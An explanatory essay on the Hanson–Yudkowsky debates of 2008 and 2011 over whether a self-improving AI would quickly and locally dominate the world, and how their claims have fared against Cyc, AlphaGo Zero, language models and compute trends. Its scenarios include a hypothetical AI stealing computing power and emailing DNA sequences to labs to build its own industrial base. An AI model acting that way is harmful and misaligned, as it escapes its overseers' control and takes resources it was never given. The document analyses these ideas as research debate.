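# The 2011 Hanson–Yudkowsky debate on AI takeoff: what each side claimed and how the claims have fared

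## The 2011 debate and the 2008 exchange before it

On 29 June 2011, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky held a debate at the trading firm Jane Street in New York. They argued over whether the first group to build an AI that can improve itself would soon dominate the world, or whether the gains would spread among many groups, as they had after the invention of farming and of industry. They had argued the same question at far greater length in 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), an ebook from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), collects the blog posts and a transcript of the live debate.

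Hanson was an associate professor of economics at George Mason University. He had worked on prediction markets since 1988 and had spent nine years as an AI researcher. Yudkowsky had co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit founded in 2000 and later renamed MIRI. His main concern was what he called Friendly AI, meaning AI whose values stay good for humans however capable it becomes. In 2008 the two co-wrote the blog Overcoming Bias, and by 2011 Yudkowsky had moved to Less Wrong.

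Hanson and Yudkowsky both started from an idea that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1965. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses every human in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. The process might happen within one machine or across a whole economy. Recursive self-improvement is the narrower case in which an AI improves the parts of itself, or of its successors, that do the improving. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about the locality of takeoff, which is how far the gains stay with one project instead of reaching its rivals.

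### The exchange on Overcoming Bias

Hanson dates the exchange from June to December 2008, though most of the posts fall in November and December. On 18 November he listed what he thought they agreed on. Both expected machine intelligence to bring almost unprecedented impact and risk, and thought it would more likely than not arrive within a century, though progress so far did not strongly suggest the next few decades. They saw two feasible routes. Programmers could write an AI directly, or engineers could produce a whole-brain emulation, a working computer model made from a scan of a particular human brain. They also thought somebody should already be working out how to make such machines friendly. Hanson expected emulation to come first, in about two to six decades, while Yudkowsky favoured the directly written AI.

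Hanson said their largest disagreement was over the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly, and without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He put it below 1% and wrote that Yudkowsky "seems to put it as over 10%", without a time frame for either figure. Yudkowsky's reply, as printed in the ebook, credits Good with the idea but doesn't address the 10%. Although that number was Hanson's reading of Yudkowsky's view, Kaj Sotala's January 2013 summary for the same volume presented it as Yudkowsky's own estimate. It may well be too low, because Haggstrom (2013), in *Reading the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate*, took Yudkowsky to consider the scenario reasonably likely, provided civilisation did not collapse first.

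Hanson based his low figure on the study of economic growth. He saw long stretches of steady growth, broken by about four jumps to a faster rate: animal brains some 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. He thought another jump was perhaps overdue, and that it would take a few years at most and leave the economy doubling every week to month. He gave a 25% to 50% chance that the pattern would not roughly continue. Hanson expected fast change, but he expected the whole economy to speed up together.

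Hanson illustrated his doubts about a local version with an imaginary company called UberTool. It has a set of tools that are good for improving one another, and it plans to improve them in a closed loop until it can burst out and dominate most industries. The nearest real case Hanson knew was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who proposed such a loop in 1962 and in 1968 demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand professionals. Engelbart's team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed without displacing much existing technology. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users, and he asked why a small team of AI minds should fare any better.

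Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop was not recursive enough. He built his case on what he called optimization power, a process's ability to hit very small targets in a very large space of possibilities. Natural selection has some of it, since it finds working animals among a vast number of useless arrangements of matter, and human engineers work far faster. But in both cases the optimizer itself hardly changes while its products accumulate. Natural selection produced brains, which produced science, but science has not rewired the brain. He argued that an AI able to rewrite its own source code would be different because it could improve the optimizer itself.

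Sotala's summary in Hanson and Yudkowsky expresses the step in calculus. If *y* is the output of the process and *t* is time, a fixed optimizer's output follows some curve *y* = *f*(*t*). Once output feeds back into the optimizer, the rate of improvement depends on the level already reached, so d*y*/d*t* = *f*(*y*). For example, a bond owner who spends the interest each year collects a total that grows in a straight line, *y* = *mt*, while one who reinvests it gets d*y*/d*t* = *my*, whose solution is exponential. Yudkowsky used the equation to argue that trends from a world without the feedback are a poor guide to a world with it. He did not think anyone could calculate an AI's growth from it. He also compared a self-improving AI to a nuclear pile, where the reaction dies away if each neutron leads to 0.9994 more and grows if each leads to 1.0006 more. He thought the AI would likewise either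 stall or improve explosively.

Hanson found this mathematics unpersuasive. He wrote that in real economies dozens of factors speed one another up, and the result is usually plain exponential growth. Anyone can get acceleration to infinity on paper by picking two such factors and leaving out diminishing returns. The objection is fair, because the equation shows only that an explosion is possible. Whether one happens depends on how strong the loop is, which neither man had a way to measure. Haggstrom, who mostly leaned towards Yudkowsky, thought the Engelbart case was still unanswered. A better word processor speeds up perhaps 2% of research work and a better AI might speed up 90%, but he could not see why the larger loop would not also run down once other bottlenecks took over.

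On 1 December 2008 Yudkowsky defined the event he was predicting, which the two men called foom, as a fast, local increase in capability. "Fast" meant weeks or hours rather than years or decades. The AI would end up far smarter than anything else around and could quickly deliver technology that would take humans decades, probably including molecular nanotechnology, which builds machines molecule by molecule. He observed that most critics objected to the speed, while Hanson objected to "local". Ten days later he loosened the definition, writing that a foom lasting two years "will still carry the weight of the argument".

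The posts also covered the economics of emulated workers, whether nanotechnology would let one group dominate, and whose values a powerful AI should serve. Hanson warned that most people would treat a project to build a world-conquering AI as an act of war if they thought it could succeed, however kind its makers said its values would be. Yudkowsky objected that a Friendly AI, as he conceived it, would not carry its programmers' personal values.

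By 7 December Hanson had concluded that "the real sticking point seems to be locality," which in turn depended on architecture and content. He defined a system's architecture as its most important and least modular features, and its content as its small modular ones. In a mind, architecture is the general design by which it learns and thinks, and content is its particular knowledge, skills and routines. If AIs improve mostly by gathering content, and developers share that content, it is hard for one project to pull far ahead. Powerful architectural insights could let one project do so, but Hanson thought it would need a very large number of them. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would multiply it by about a million, and he judged that nowhere near enough. Yudkowsky replied on 11 December that intelligence is mostly about architecture, and architecture mostly about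 deep insights.

### The evening at Jane Street

The live debate was private. Hanson's post of 3 July 2011, *Debating Yudkowsky* on Overcoming Bias, places it on the previous Wednesday, 29 June, which is also the date on the transcript. The LessWrong wiki page *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* gives the date as "Wednesday June 30", but 30 June was a Thursday. The session ran for about ninety minutes. Yudkowsky spoke first, then Hanson, for about five minutes each. They then questioned each other freely, took questions from the audience and finished with short closing statements.

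Yudkowsky spoke for the motion and Hanson against, though neither was sure of its exact wording when the evening began. The moderator remarked that settling on the motion had taken a whole debate. On stage, Hanson recalled it as the claim that the first movers in an intelligence explosion "will soon dominate a larger fraction of the future world" than the pioneers of farming and industry did. In his post four days later, his version was that the AI pioneers "will quickly control a much larger fraction of their new world".

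The word "much" changes what would count as a win. Hanson told the audience that the farming revolution was roughly an even split between farmers who spread into new territory and locals who copied them. By his account, Edinburgh gained some advantage from the start of the Industrial Revolution but did not take over the world. If a few AI companies ended up with a somewhat bigger share of the new economy than the early industrial regions had of theirs, Yudkowsky would win under "larger" without any foom, but might not under "much larger". Both versions also leave "soon" undefined and don't specify whether the first mover is a laboratory, a company or a country.

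Readers ran into this problem immediately. In the Less Wrong discussion thread *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, one commenter called the motion pretty obviously true, since Google and Facebook already controlled more of the world than early farmers or industrialists had. The commenter thought the only question left was how much counts as "much". Others replied that those firms were not first movers in anything like an intelligence explosion, and that Google's revenue was a fraction of Walmart's.

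Before the speeches, 45 people were for the motion, Yudkowsky's side, and 40 were against it, Hanson's side. Afterwards 32 were for it and 33 against. Yudkowsky's share of those who took a side fell from 52.9% to 49.2%. Both sides lost votes, and the total fell from 85 to 65. The moderator declared for "against", but called the tally highly unscientific and said that many more people were now undecided, without giving a count. A commenter in the Less Wrong thread noticed that the 20 lost votes outnumbered the six-vote change in the margin. The audience handed in its second vote during the questions, before either man summed up.

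The clearest effect of the 2011 debate was that fewer people felt able to choose a side. Hanson put "won" in quotation marks when he reported the result on Overcoming Bias. He counted it as his second such win, after a debate with the economist Bryan Caplan in which the gap had closed from 42–10 to 25–20, and added that the wins probably reflected little on him, "since contrarians usually 'win' such debates".

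### What changed between 2008 and 2011

The live debate returned to the question Hanson had ended on in 2008. Nearly all of it concerned locality and whether a mind gets its power from architecture or from content. Optimization power, which had filled whole posts in 2008, got only a few remarks and a brief comparison with a nuclear pile. Nanotechnology came up as an example of how a clever machine might act on the world. Emulation came up mainly because Hanson raised it, and values were hardly discussed. In closing, Yudkowsky said they had not discussed whether the outcome would be bad for humans, and that even a takeoff shared among many AIs would leave behind everyone with a biological brain. He had made a similar point in 2008, when he told Hanson that it is much easier to argue that AIs will not outrun one another than that they will not outrun people.

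Hanson's tone was milder on stage. He began by granting that there was a chance Yudkowsky was right, though he gave no percentage, and that people should be working on the problem. He also described a case that would fit Yudkowsky's fears, though he thought it relatively unlikely. If computing power were already cheap when a team first got a brain emulation to work, that team could run a great many copies very fast.

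Hanson also sharpened the claim he was attacking. Yudkowsky had introduced the phrase "a brain in a box in a basement" for a small project whose AI outgrows the rest of the world, and Hanson held him to it, comparing the scenario to Bond villains and Captain Nemo. In Hanson's version, the machine starts out knowing hardly anything and must outcompete everyone by itself. Yudkowsky's project was less isolated, since his team would build on published research and its AI would take in much of what it needed from the Internet. Yudkowsky became more definite about how few insights separated the AI of 2011 from a working mind, guessing about ten. He also conceded that in practice a team whose emulations ran 10% faster would not capture all the customers.

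The stated speed of a foom also varied, more in Hanson's descriptions than in Yudkowsky's own words. Yudkowsky never said on stage how long one would take. The figures below all come from Hanson and Yudkowsky.

| Date | Who | Time a foom would take |
|---|---|---|
| 1 December 2008 | Yudkowsky | Weeks or hours |
| 7 December 2008 | Hanson, describing Yudkowsky's view | Within a few weeks |
| 10 December 2008 | Hanson, describing Yudkowsky's view | Roughly a week |
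| 11 December 2008 | Yudkowsky | Two years would be enough for the argument |
| 29 June 2011 | Hanson, describing Yudkowsky's view | A few weeks |
| 18 February 2013 | Hanson, describing Yudkowsky's view | A short time, such as a weekend |

A takeoff of eighteen months would therefore refute the claim as Hanson stated it in 2013, but not Yudkowsky's position of 11 December 2008.

### The ebook

MIRI's volume runs to about 730 pages. Most of them hold the blog posts, each with selected comments by the two men, along with two guest posts by Carl Shulman and one by James Miller. Two follow-ups by Hanson come after the 2011 transcript. The first is his post of 3 July 2011, and in the second, from February 2013, he defends the literature on economic growth as the right place to look for comparisons. Sotala's summary comes next, and the last and longest item is Yudkowsky's 2013 technical report,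 *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. Haggstrom found Sotala's summary fair but saw little need for it. He recommended the report as a more rigorous statement of Yudkowsky's case, with quite a few ideas that were new since 2008 and 2011. Caplan, announcing the book on Econlib (2013), doubted that superintelligence would come at all but, supposing it did, sided with Hanson.

The editor sometimes placed posts out of chronological order to keep an argument together, which can mislead readers about when a claim was made. For example, one Hanson post mocks the idea that a single deep theory of cities could let its discoverers take over the world. It appears among the posts of December 2008, but he wrote it in February 2010.

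## What each side argued at Jane Street

Yudkowsky argued for a local takeoff by pointing to the gap between chimpanzees and humans, while Hanson disagreed based on how cities and industries improve. The debate transcript is in Hanson and Yudkowsky, and Hanson's post on Overcoming Bias adds several replies he did not give during the debate.

### Chimpanzees and the missing insights

The chimpanzee line split from the human one about five million years ago, which Yudkowsky thought was too little time for evolution to build much complex new machinery. Brain scans show almost the same areas in both species, though some are larger in humans. Chimpanzees know things that people don't, such as how to draw ants out of a nest with a branch, but they don't do better than people in any science. Yudkowsky concluded that a small change in architecture had let humans produce in hours the kind of content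 that took natural selection millions of years. He admitted that he was reasoning from one sample.

Hanson agreed that humans had outcompeted every other species, but he credited culture. Language let people pass on what they had learned, and he thought culture brings only minor benefits until a species has enough of it, so a modest difference between brains could lead to an enormous difference between societies. He also thought chimpanzees could do many human jobs, even some in laboratories, if they were willing to take orders, which few animal species are. Yudkowsky asked whether tame chimpanzees would make good scientists. He mentioned Kanzi, a bonobo he called probably the world's smartest chimpanzee, who picked up human skills as an infant while researchers were trying to teach them to his mother, but who still did no science. Hanson answered in his post that people with low IQs can't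 work at the top levels of society either, and that there is no reason to think they lack a special piece of architecture.

Hanson's point about taking orders doesn't explain the bonobo Kanzi, though it does explain why chimpanzees don't sweep floors. His point about culture is better, but the ability to sustain culture might be the small change Yudkowsky had in mind. Hanson more or less accepted this possibility on stage and asked how many more such changes were left to find.

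Yudkowsky guessed about ten insights, each as large as the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causality. He reached this number by comparing what a standard encyclopedia of cognitive science could explain with what it couldn't, and he called this one of his more intuitive claims. *Partial Transcript of the Hanson-Yudkowsky June 2011 Debate*, typed up by a Less Wrong reader, is missing a word, so it reads as if he said that the brain probably involves 1,000 deep insights, a number he went on to rule out.

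He had some evidence that the total was small. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes, of which he took at least 90% to be junk, and its roughly 30,000 genes have to specify the whole body as well as the brain. He thought the brain's design was simpler than Windows Vista. Natural selection, which produced that design, was also simple and very slow. If two parents have sixteen children and only two survive to breed, selection narrows the field by a factor of eight, which is log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information in a generation. But the size of the genome limits only what a brain starts with, and an adult mind also holds what it has learned since.

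Hanson objected that a basement AI would need a series of powerful architectural discoveries to beat the world. Yudkowsky replied that "you just need one or two." This is compatible with his guess of ten if a working mind requires ten in total and a team needs only one or two that its rivals lack, though he didn't put it that way. Later he suggested that one project might have five insights of its own and take another ten from published work.

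Yudkowsky also argued that the human design leaves plenty of room for improvement. Most people fail the Wason selection task, a puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a simple rule, and psychologists have catalogued many similar errors. A gap of 30 IQ points makes a large practical difference at work, but he thought new brain areas could make a far larger one. Hanson replied in his post that any mind must trade accuracy against speed and cost, so cheaper computing would reduce such errors without a new architecture. As for IQ, people who do well on one mental task tend to do well on others, and he thought this might be because clever people marry each other, or because of some overall feature of brain chemistry.

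### From a working prototype to a lead

Yudkowsky then listed what a machine could add once a team had the design, beginning with speed. His laptop ran at about two billion cycles a second and a neuron at about two hundred, a ratio of ten million. He assumed a smaller speedup of one million, which would let the machine do a year's thinking in about 31.5 seconds. He said that all the time since Socrates would pass in about eight hours. At that rate 2,400 years would actually take about 21 hours, but the error doesn't affect his point. A faster clock wouldn't be enough by itself, because billions of neurons work at the same time, and Yudkowsky made the speedup conditional on an architecture that lets the chip do what the brain does.

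Yudkowsky argued that the machine could also read and rewrite every part of itself, run controlled experiments on its own ways of thinking, copy the ones that worked, and buy or steal more computing power. Humans can do very little of this. He also expected a mind that grew internally to gain far more than a group of separate minds that could only talk to one another. As evidence, he said that a human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, yet four chimpanzees can't compete with one person, and that doubling the number of researchers doubles the number of papers without doubling progress.

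Hanson repeatedly argued that such a machine would know little at the start. Yudkowsky again answered that an AI able to understand the Internet could absorb it very quickly.

A trader in the audience objected that the AI would still have to deal with exchanges, mines and factories at human speed. Yudkowsky replied that humans built their own factories instead of waiting for evolution to give them new limbs, and that an AI could likewise work around existing industry. He said that if it worked out how proteins fold, it could email a DNA sequence to a laboratory and receive the proteins in 72 hours. At a million-fold speedup, that wait would feel like about 8,200 years to the AI, but he thought it a very short time for building an industrial base. He added that there might be faster ways.

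Hanson's best reply was that "lots of people have those machines in their basements." Fast chips and editable code give an AI an advantage over people, but not over another AI that has them too. In his post he therefore excluded them from the insights that could put one team ahead. Yudkowsky expected one project to cross the threshold first, while people who couldn't modify their brains were still doing all the other thinking on the planet. At a million-fold speedup, a one-day lead would give that project more than 2,700 years of thinking time. But the first version might be much slower than that. Yudkowsky himself said that when first switched on, it would be immensely faster than a person at arithmetic but might be a bit slower at basic research.

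### Minds as cities

Hanson compared the mind to New York. A planner could build a city with a better layout in the desert, but hardly anyone would move there, because New York's value lies in the many people and businesses it already has. He thought a mind's power likewise came from all the knowledge and routines it had picked up. Yudkowsky thought intelligence was more like a car, a machine with a particular design that does a particular job. He also compared it to the heart, since the body has one large heart rather than a hundred small ones spread around it.

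Hanson relied first on research showing that most of the value of innovation comes from many small improvements. Locomotives, for example, became faster and more efficient through many small steps. Big improvements that help with many tasks are rarer, and they usually need many small ones to support them. Intelligence covers almost every mental task, so he expected very few single ideas to improve all of it at once.

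Hanson's other evidence came from AI itself. Older researchers had told him that new architectures were nearly always rearrangements of old ones. He said most successes came when hardware became cheap enough to run old methods with more computing power, or when a team combined many small contributions. His example was Watson, the IBM system that had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* that February. He expected future superintelligences to owe their abilities mainly to content and computing power. Yudkowsky told the audience that AI was a matter of finding bright researchers and giving them freedom, and that adding more people or computers wouldn't solve the problem.

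They also disagreed about Eurisko, a self-modifying program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat. By Hanson's account, it was the AI system whose architecture Yudkowsky most respected. Its self-improvement slowed and then stopped. Lenat decided that it had too little knowledge, and then built Cyc, a huge store of everyday knowledge. Yudkowsky said that Cyc now had the knowledge and had not taken off either, which he counted as a little evidence against Hanson. Hanson replied that nobody knew how much knowledge would be enough, and added in his post that Lenat may have collected the wrong kind. That may be so, but it makes Hanson's claim about content very hard to test. Hanson also said that most senior AI researchers found a foom implausible, and Yudkowsky replied that he'd like to see that poll.

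Yudkowsky thought Hanson had to show both that content was important and that there was no "master trick" for producing it. He thought learning looked like such a trick, and so did science, since chemists and biologists share the experimental method and built their special skills on it. Hanson replied in his post that science needed enough people in contact with one another, but no change in the brain. Yudkowsky accepted that progress would eventually come in small steps, but he expected a few very large ones first.

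Hanson kept the comparison in his later book on brain emulations, *The Age of Em*. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reprints a passage that groups brains with ecosystems, bacteria, cities and economies as systems in which architecture matters less than having many capable details. The passage gives fifteen reasons to doubt a local intelligence explosion. A reader complained that the works Hanson cited in support were much less definite than he was, and Muehlhauser agreed.

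### Leaks between rivals

A valuable discovery gives its owner little advantage if everyone soon has it. Hanson said companies that settle in Silicon Valley accept losing some secrets through departing employees because they gain other companies' secrets the same way. If a team and its rivals each have thirty insights that the other lacks, the team's overall lead may be small.

Yudkowsky saw no sign of this sharing in AI. Projects in 2011 tended to write their own code and used little of one another's content, so he compared them to species, which don't exchange genes. He knew of no group of trading firms that swapped innovations privately, and he said the US National Security Agency spends money on secrecy and keeps its secrets. Hanson asked why ordinary firms don't keep more secrets if they only have to pay for it. He thought AI projects looked isolated because they were research prototypes.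 He compared them to early cars, which didn't have to fit a network of roads, suppliers and filling stations as later cars did, and he expected an industry of smart machines to develop shared standards too. The dispute therefore depends largely on whether the decisive AI appears before or after AI becomes a large industry.

Hanson also argued from history. Chimpanzees gained nothing when humans developed culture, because they could not copy humans or trade with them, but the neighbours of the first farmers and factories shared in the gains. In 2013 Hanson wrote that the gains from these three transitions had spread "increasingly equally." He thought all three came about mainly through better ways of sharing innovations. Three events make a very short trend, though, and Yudkowsky expected AI to resemble the first.

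A woman in the audience asked whether many small improvements would soon look like one or two big ones if each made the next easier. Hanson replied that this depended on how many people were contributing. A popular programming language improves faster than an obscure one because more users work on it, and a lone team in a basement would need a huge advantage to make up for its lack of users. A commenter on Overcoming Bias suggested that the first AI researcher better than any human might provide that advantage by producing ten or a hundred times as many insights a week, even if each was small. That would weaken Hanson's argument considerably, unless rival teams got similar AI researchers at about the same time.

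### Two questions

About halfway through, Yudkowsky complained that they were mixing up the question of whether a mind far better than a human's is possible with the question of who would develop it and whether they would share their insights as they went. He said Hanson seemed to be "equivocating" between denying that such a mind is possible and saying that many groups would develop one together.

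This had some basis, since two of Hanson's remarks suggest doubt about the gap. He had said that decades of computers had not much changed the economy's growth rate, and that he wasn't sure it made sense to talk of a machine that was simply very intelligent. Yudkowsky answered the first remark by saying that computers had been running spreadsheets, which no one would expect to take over the world. But when an audience member asked whether an object the size of the room, from a thousand years in the future, could be used to conquer the present, Hanson had no doubt that it could, and he thought one the size of a mobile phone probably could too.

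Hanson's position was consistent. He accepted that vastly more powerful minds were possible but denied that there was a shortcut to them. If the improvements are numerous and small, they take time to collect and many groups will find them, which would make a foom both slower and less local. Yudkowsky's distinction is still useful, because evidence that machines can far surpass people doesn't by itself show that one project will get there alone.

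### The emulation threshold and the agreed conditional

Hanson granted Yudkowsky the case in which the first brain emulation arrives when computing is already cheap. This case depends on a sharp threshold. An emulation is useless until it is right, at which point it works as well as the person whose brain it copies and has all that person's knowledge.

The danger depends on which part of the technology comes last. If scanning came last, Hanson expected a large consortium to pay for the final scan together. He thought it would be more dangerous if modelling, the step that turns a scan into working brain cells, came last, because nobody could predict when a team would solve it. If every team's emulations ran twenty times faster than people, at about the same cost, the whole economy would grow faster without putting any one team ahead.

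Yudkowsky saw the same kind of threshold between chimpanzees and humans. He said that dialling 90% of his phone number correctly does not get you 90% of Eliezer Yudkowsky. Hanson accepted such a threshold for emulations but remained sceptical of one between chimpanzees and humans.

Near the end, an audience member asked whether a local takeoff would be more likely if AI took only a short time to go from a tenth of human ability to ten times human ability. Yudkowsky said yes. Hanson first wanted to know how fast everything else was moving, since a year is a long time in an economy that doubles every month. He then agreed that, with all other speeds held constant, a faster transition is more likely to be local. A one-year takeoff could therefore be local if ideas take three years to spread between laboratories, but widely shared if they spread in a month.

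### Which comparisons to trust

The two men also disagreed about what should count as evidence. Hanson argued from past jumps in growth. By March 2010, in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky had criticized a habit he saw in this argument as "reference class tennis", in which each player picks a different set of past events and declares that the future will be like them.

Yudkowsky accepted that past cases sometimes predict better than detailed reasoning. Japanese students who expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline finished one day before it, and they could have predicted this by remembering the last time. But that method works when there are many past cases that closely resemble one another and the new one. The growth jumps are few, and Yudkowsky thought self-improving AI was too unlike them. If he had to argue from past cases, he would compare it to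 the origin of life and to the move from evolution to human design, and would conclude that forecasts of more of the same end up far too cautious. He preferred to reason about causes, even if that gave only vague predictions. Hanson replied in the comments that he had never tried to end the discussion with one projection, and that the issue was how well grounded each man's concepts were.

Yudkowsky repeated the complaint in June 2012, saying that the industrial and farming revolutions were Hanson's "one true analogy." In a February 2013 reply, reprinted in Hanson and Yudkowsky, Hanson denied that any law required AI to follow the earlier jumps, and called them a useful but weak starting point. He argued that dozens of factors affecting growth had come and gone over the last few million years, but the overall growth rate had risen suddenly and stayed up only three times. AIs' ability to redesign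 themselves would be one more factor, so he thought it unlikely to cause a foom unless there was a particular reason to think it special. To judge that, he preferred concepts that economists had already tested on real cases of growth to new ones such as Yudkowsky's.

Economists tested those concepts on economies in which people did the thinking, and Yudkowsky argued that this would change. Hanson's rule is a sensible defence against attractive but untested theories, but anyone following it would be slow to recognise a real exception. He did limit the rule, writing that the study of economic growth should guide thinking about AI "until we actually see substantial AI self-growth."

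## How the claims about architecture, knowledge and computing power have fared

The fullest attempt to score the debate appeared on Less Wrong in 2023. Its pseudonymous author searched the ebook for predictions that the next fifteen years or so had tested. For each, the author asked whether a reader who trusted Hanson or one who trusted Yudkowsky would have been more surprised by events. By this test, Yudkowsky did better on the Cyc project and on AI arriving before brain emulations, while Hanson did better on computing power and on two questions about sharing between AI systems. The author found the disputes over human knowledge, simple architectures and the number of insights harder to judge, because so much depended on how one interpreted the two men. The author concluded that Hanson had probably done a little better overall, but could see a case for anything from a tie to a clear win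 for him.

Asking about surprise is a reasonable way to score people who rarely gave numbers, but it favours vague forecasts, since these surprise nobody. The scorecard also treats the ebook as one body of work, although its texts run from 2008 to 2013. The author wrote that Yudkowsky had softened his view on sharing algorithms by the time of the 2011 debate, but the passage cited, on page 663, is from Yudkowsky's 2013 technical report. Most of the author's quotations from Yudkowsky on computing power also come from that report, so they are weak evidence of what he argued at Jane Street.

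### Cyc and brain emulations

Hanson's worst prediction was about Cyc, Lenat's store of everyday knowledge. In a December 2008 post, reprinted in Hanson and Yudkowsky, he praised Cyc's size and scope. Lenat planned to enter knowledge by hand until a system knew enough to read and learn for itself, and Hanson found this reasonable. He expected serious AI projects to import Cyc's contents if knowing a lot mattered anywhere near as much as Lenat thought.

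Yudkowsky thought Cyc contained almost no knowledge. He proposed replacing every English name in an AI system with a random string of letters and seeing what the system could still do. The chess computer Deep Blue would play as well as before. Cyc might still count and check some simple logic, but he thought none of its supposed knowledge of the world would remain. In June 2011 he told the Jane Street audience that Cyc didn't seem to work even as well as Eurisko, and that the case for it had been "incrementally more and more falsified." Hanson still called Cyc impressive, but he agreed that it wouldn't replace people any time soon, and by July he had begun to doubt Lenat's choice of content.

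Yudkowsky was right about this in both years. By 2023 Cyc held about 25 million hand-written statements, by its makers' count, and still had customers, who could check how it reached its conclusions. But the leading AI systems don't need it, because they learn from ordinary text. This is strong evidence against writing knowledge in by hand. A mind may still need a great deal of knowledge, since the systems that overtook Cyc learned far more than Lenat's team could have typed.

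Yudkowsky was also right in 2008 to expect directly written AI before emulations, since nobody has yet emulated a human brain. He deserves only a little credit, because both men said they were very uncertain about dates.

### AlphaGo Zero

The first big argument over new evidence came in October 2017, when Google's AI laboratory DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. Earlier versions had learned partly from the games of human experts and used one neural network to suggest moves and another to judge positions. AlphaGo Zero used a single network for both tasks and learned only by playing against itself. It passed the best human players after three days and became the strongest version DeepMind had built.

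In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), Yudkowsky counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side. DeepMind's program played better without any of the knowledge of Go that people had built up over centuries. He thought Hanson's view implied that a laboratory would need many specialised parts from a wide market of suppliers, but DeepMind had pulled ahead with a simpler design. Go programs had also gone from never beating a professional to playing far better than any human in about two years, without any AI improving itself. He said he would have lost money betting against such speed. He accepted that Go is a closed system and that AlphaGo is not a general AI.

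Hanson replied that he had never denied the power of simple tools on particular tasks. He said computers already used short, general methods to sort lists and fit statistical trends far better than people could, and AlphaGo Zero added one more such method. His question was whether one system could outdo the rest of the world across a range of tasks as broad as the economy. Most software that does broad work combines many simple tools in complicated ways, so he expected the details to matter more than the architecture. He added that at past rates of progress human-level AI might take centuries, an estimate that now looks far too long.

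Hanson's main point was fair, because Go has exact rules and gives a program an unlimited supply of practice games. DeepMind's later system for the video game StarCraft II, where players can't see the whole map, needed human games to get started. But his reply narrows the original claim about content to broad systems, and he said the best evidence would be how complex such systems turned out to be.

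### Language models

Language models are the first artificial systems broad enough for that test. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text. Developers train it on a large share of everything people have written, then train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks.

Hanson can point to the amount of human content used to train AI models. At Jane Street he said that if people with better brains were left alone in a forest, the rest of humanity would still outcompete them because it had far more accumulated knowledge. Developers now work hard to collect that knowledge and to find the right mixture of web pages, computer code and scientific papers. In its 2023 description of its model PaLM 2, Google listed 18 people for work on data, more than it listed for architecture.

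Hanson also sided with the AI researcher Peter Norvig, who had just been arguing with the linguist Noam Chomsky about language. Hanson said that linguistics had no simple, elegant theory and was mostly messy detail. Language models support this view, since their developers never wrote down a theory of grammar for them to follow.

Yudkowsky can point to how language models learn the messy detail, which looks a lot like the "master trick" he described in 2011. They learn law, chemistry and cookery by one general method, without a separate module for each. Hanson had told the traders that their employees were valuable largely because they had learned particular jobs, but the same basic training now prepares one model for a great many jobs.

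Yudkowsky described a mind that would already be powerful before it read the Internet to catch up on facts. Language models instead become capable by training on that content, which makes architecture and content much harder to separate than either man assumed.

Yudkowsky later claimed a bigger success, telling the AI researcher Richard Ngo in a published conversation that reality had turned out to be "far to the Eliezer side of Eliezer." He meant that OpenAI's language model GPT-3 had a simpler architecture and a wider range of abilities than he had expected, whereas Hanson had expected developers to train separate systems for separate fields. Yudkowsky recalled arguing at the time that humans can design cars even though they have a visual cortex but no "Car Design Cortex".

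The 2023 scorecard reports that a search of the ebook for "car", "automobile" and "cortex" did not find that argument. The nearest passage is a claim that an AI able to match people at biology research would probably be able to learn many other jobs as well. That predicts a broad range of abilities, but not that a simple architecture would be enough. The ebook reprints only some of the comments, so Yudkowsky may have made the argument elsewhere. But he has said that the simplicity surprised him, so he can't be credited with predicting it. The simplicity does count against Hanson's expectation of many specialised parts.

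### Computing power

In December 2008 Yudkowsky roughly estimated that a mind about as smart as a human's could run on a desktop computer of that year, or perhaps even one from 1996. In 2011 he told the Jane Street audience that AI was not a matter of "throw warm computers at the problem." In 2013 he wrote that he expected better algorithms to matter more than hardware in an intelligence explosion, though he couldn't rule out a large agency using huge amounts of hardware from the start.

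Hanson wrote less about the subject and was less consistent. On stage he played down the importance of raw computation, but four days later he wrote that AI succeeds when hardware becomes cheap enough "to implement old methods more vigorously."

That sentence is a good description of what happened the following year. Neural networks were decades old by 2012, when the makers of the image-recognition system AlexNet ran one on graphics chips. This let them train a much larger network than before in about a week. From then until 2020, the computing power used in large training runs doubled roughly every six months. This would have very much surprised anyone who had believed Yudkowsky, and the scorecard's author was right to give Hanson the point for those years.

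Yudkowsky has since said that researchers needed so much computing power because of their own limitations, and that nothing in computer science required it. That may be true, but it's hard to think of any result that would count against it. He has also admitted that he was unpleasantly surprised by how much the systems gained from more computing power.

Newer evidence is more favorable to him. Researchers usually measure progress in algorithms by how much less compute a newer method needs to reach the same ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) put the results of many tests on a single scale and estimated that the compute needed falls to about a sixth each year, equivalent to a sixfold increase in compute. This estimate was higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them. The computing budgets of notable models have grown more slowly, by about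 fourfold a year.

All these figures are very uncertain. Anson Ho's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Epoch AI, 2026) collected the published estimates, which ranged from about 1.1 to 300 times a year with their margins of error included. Ho's best guess was ten times a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure was between two and fifty.

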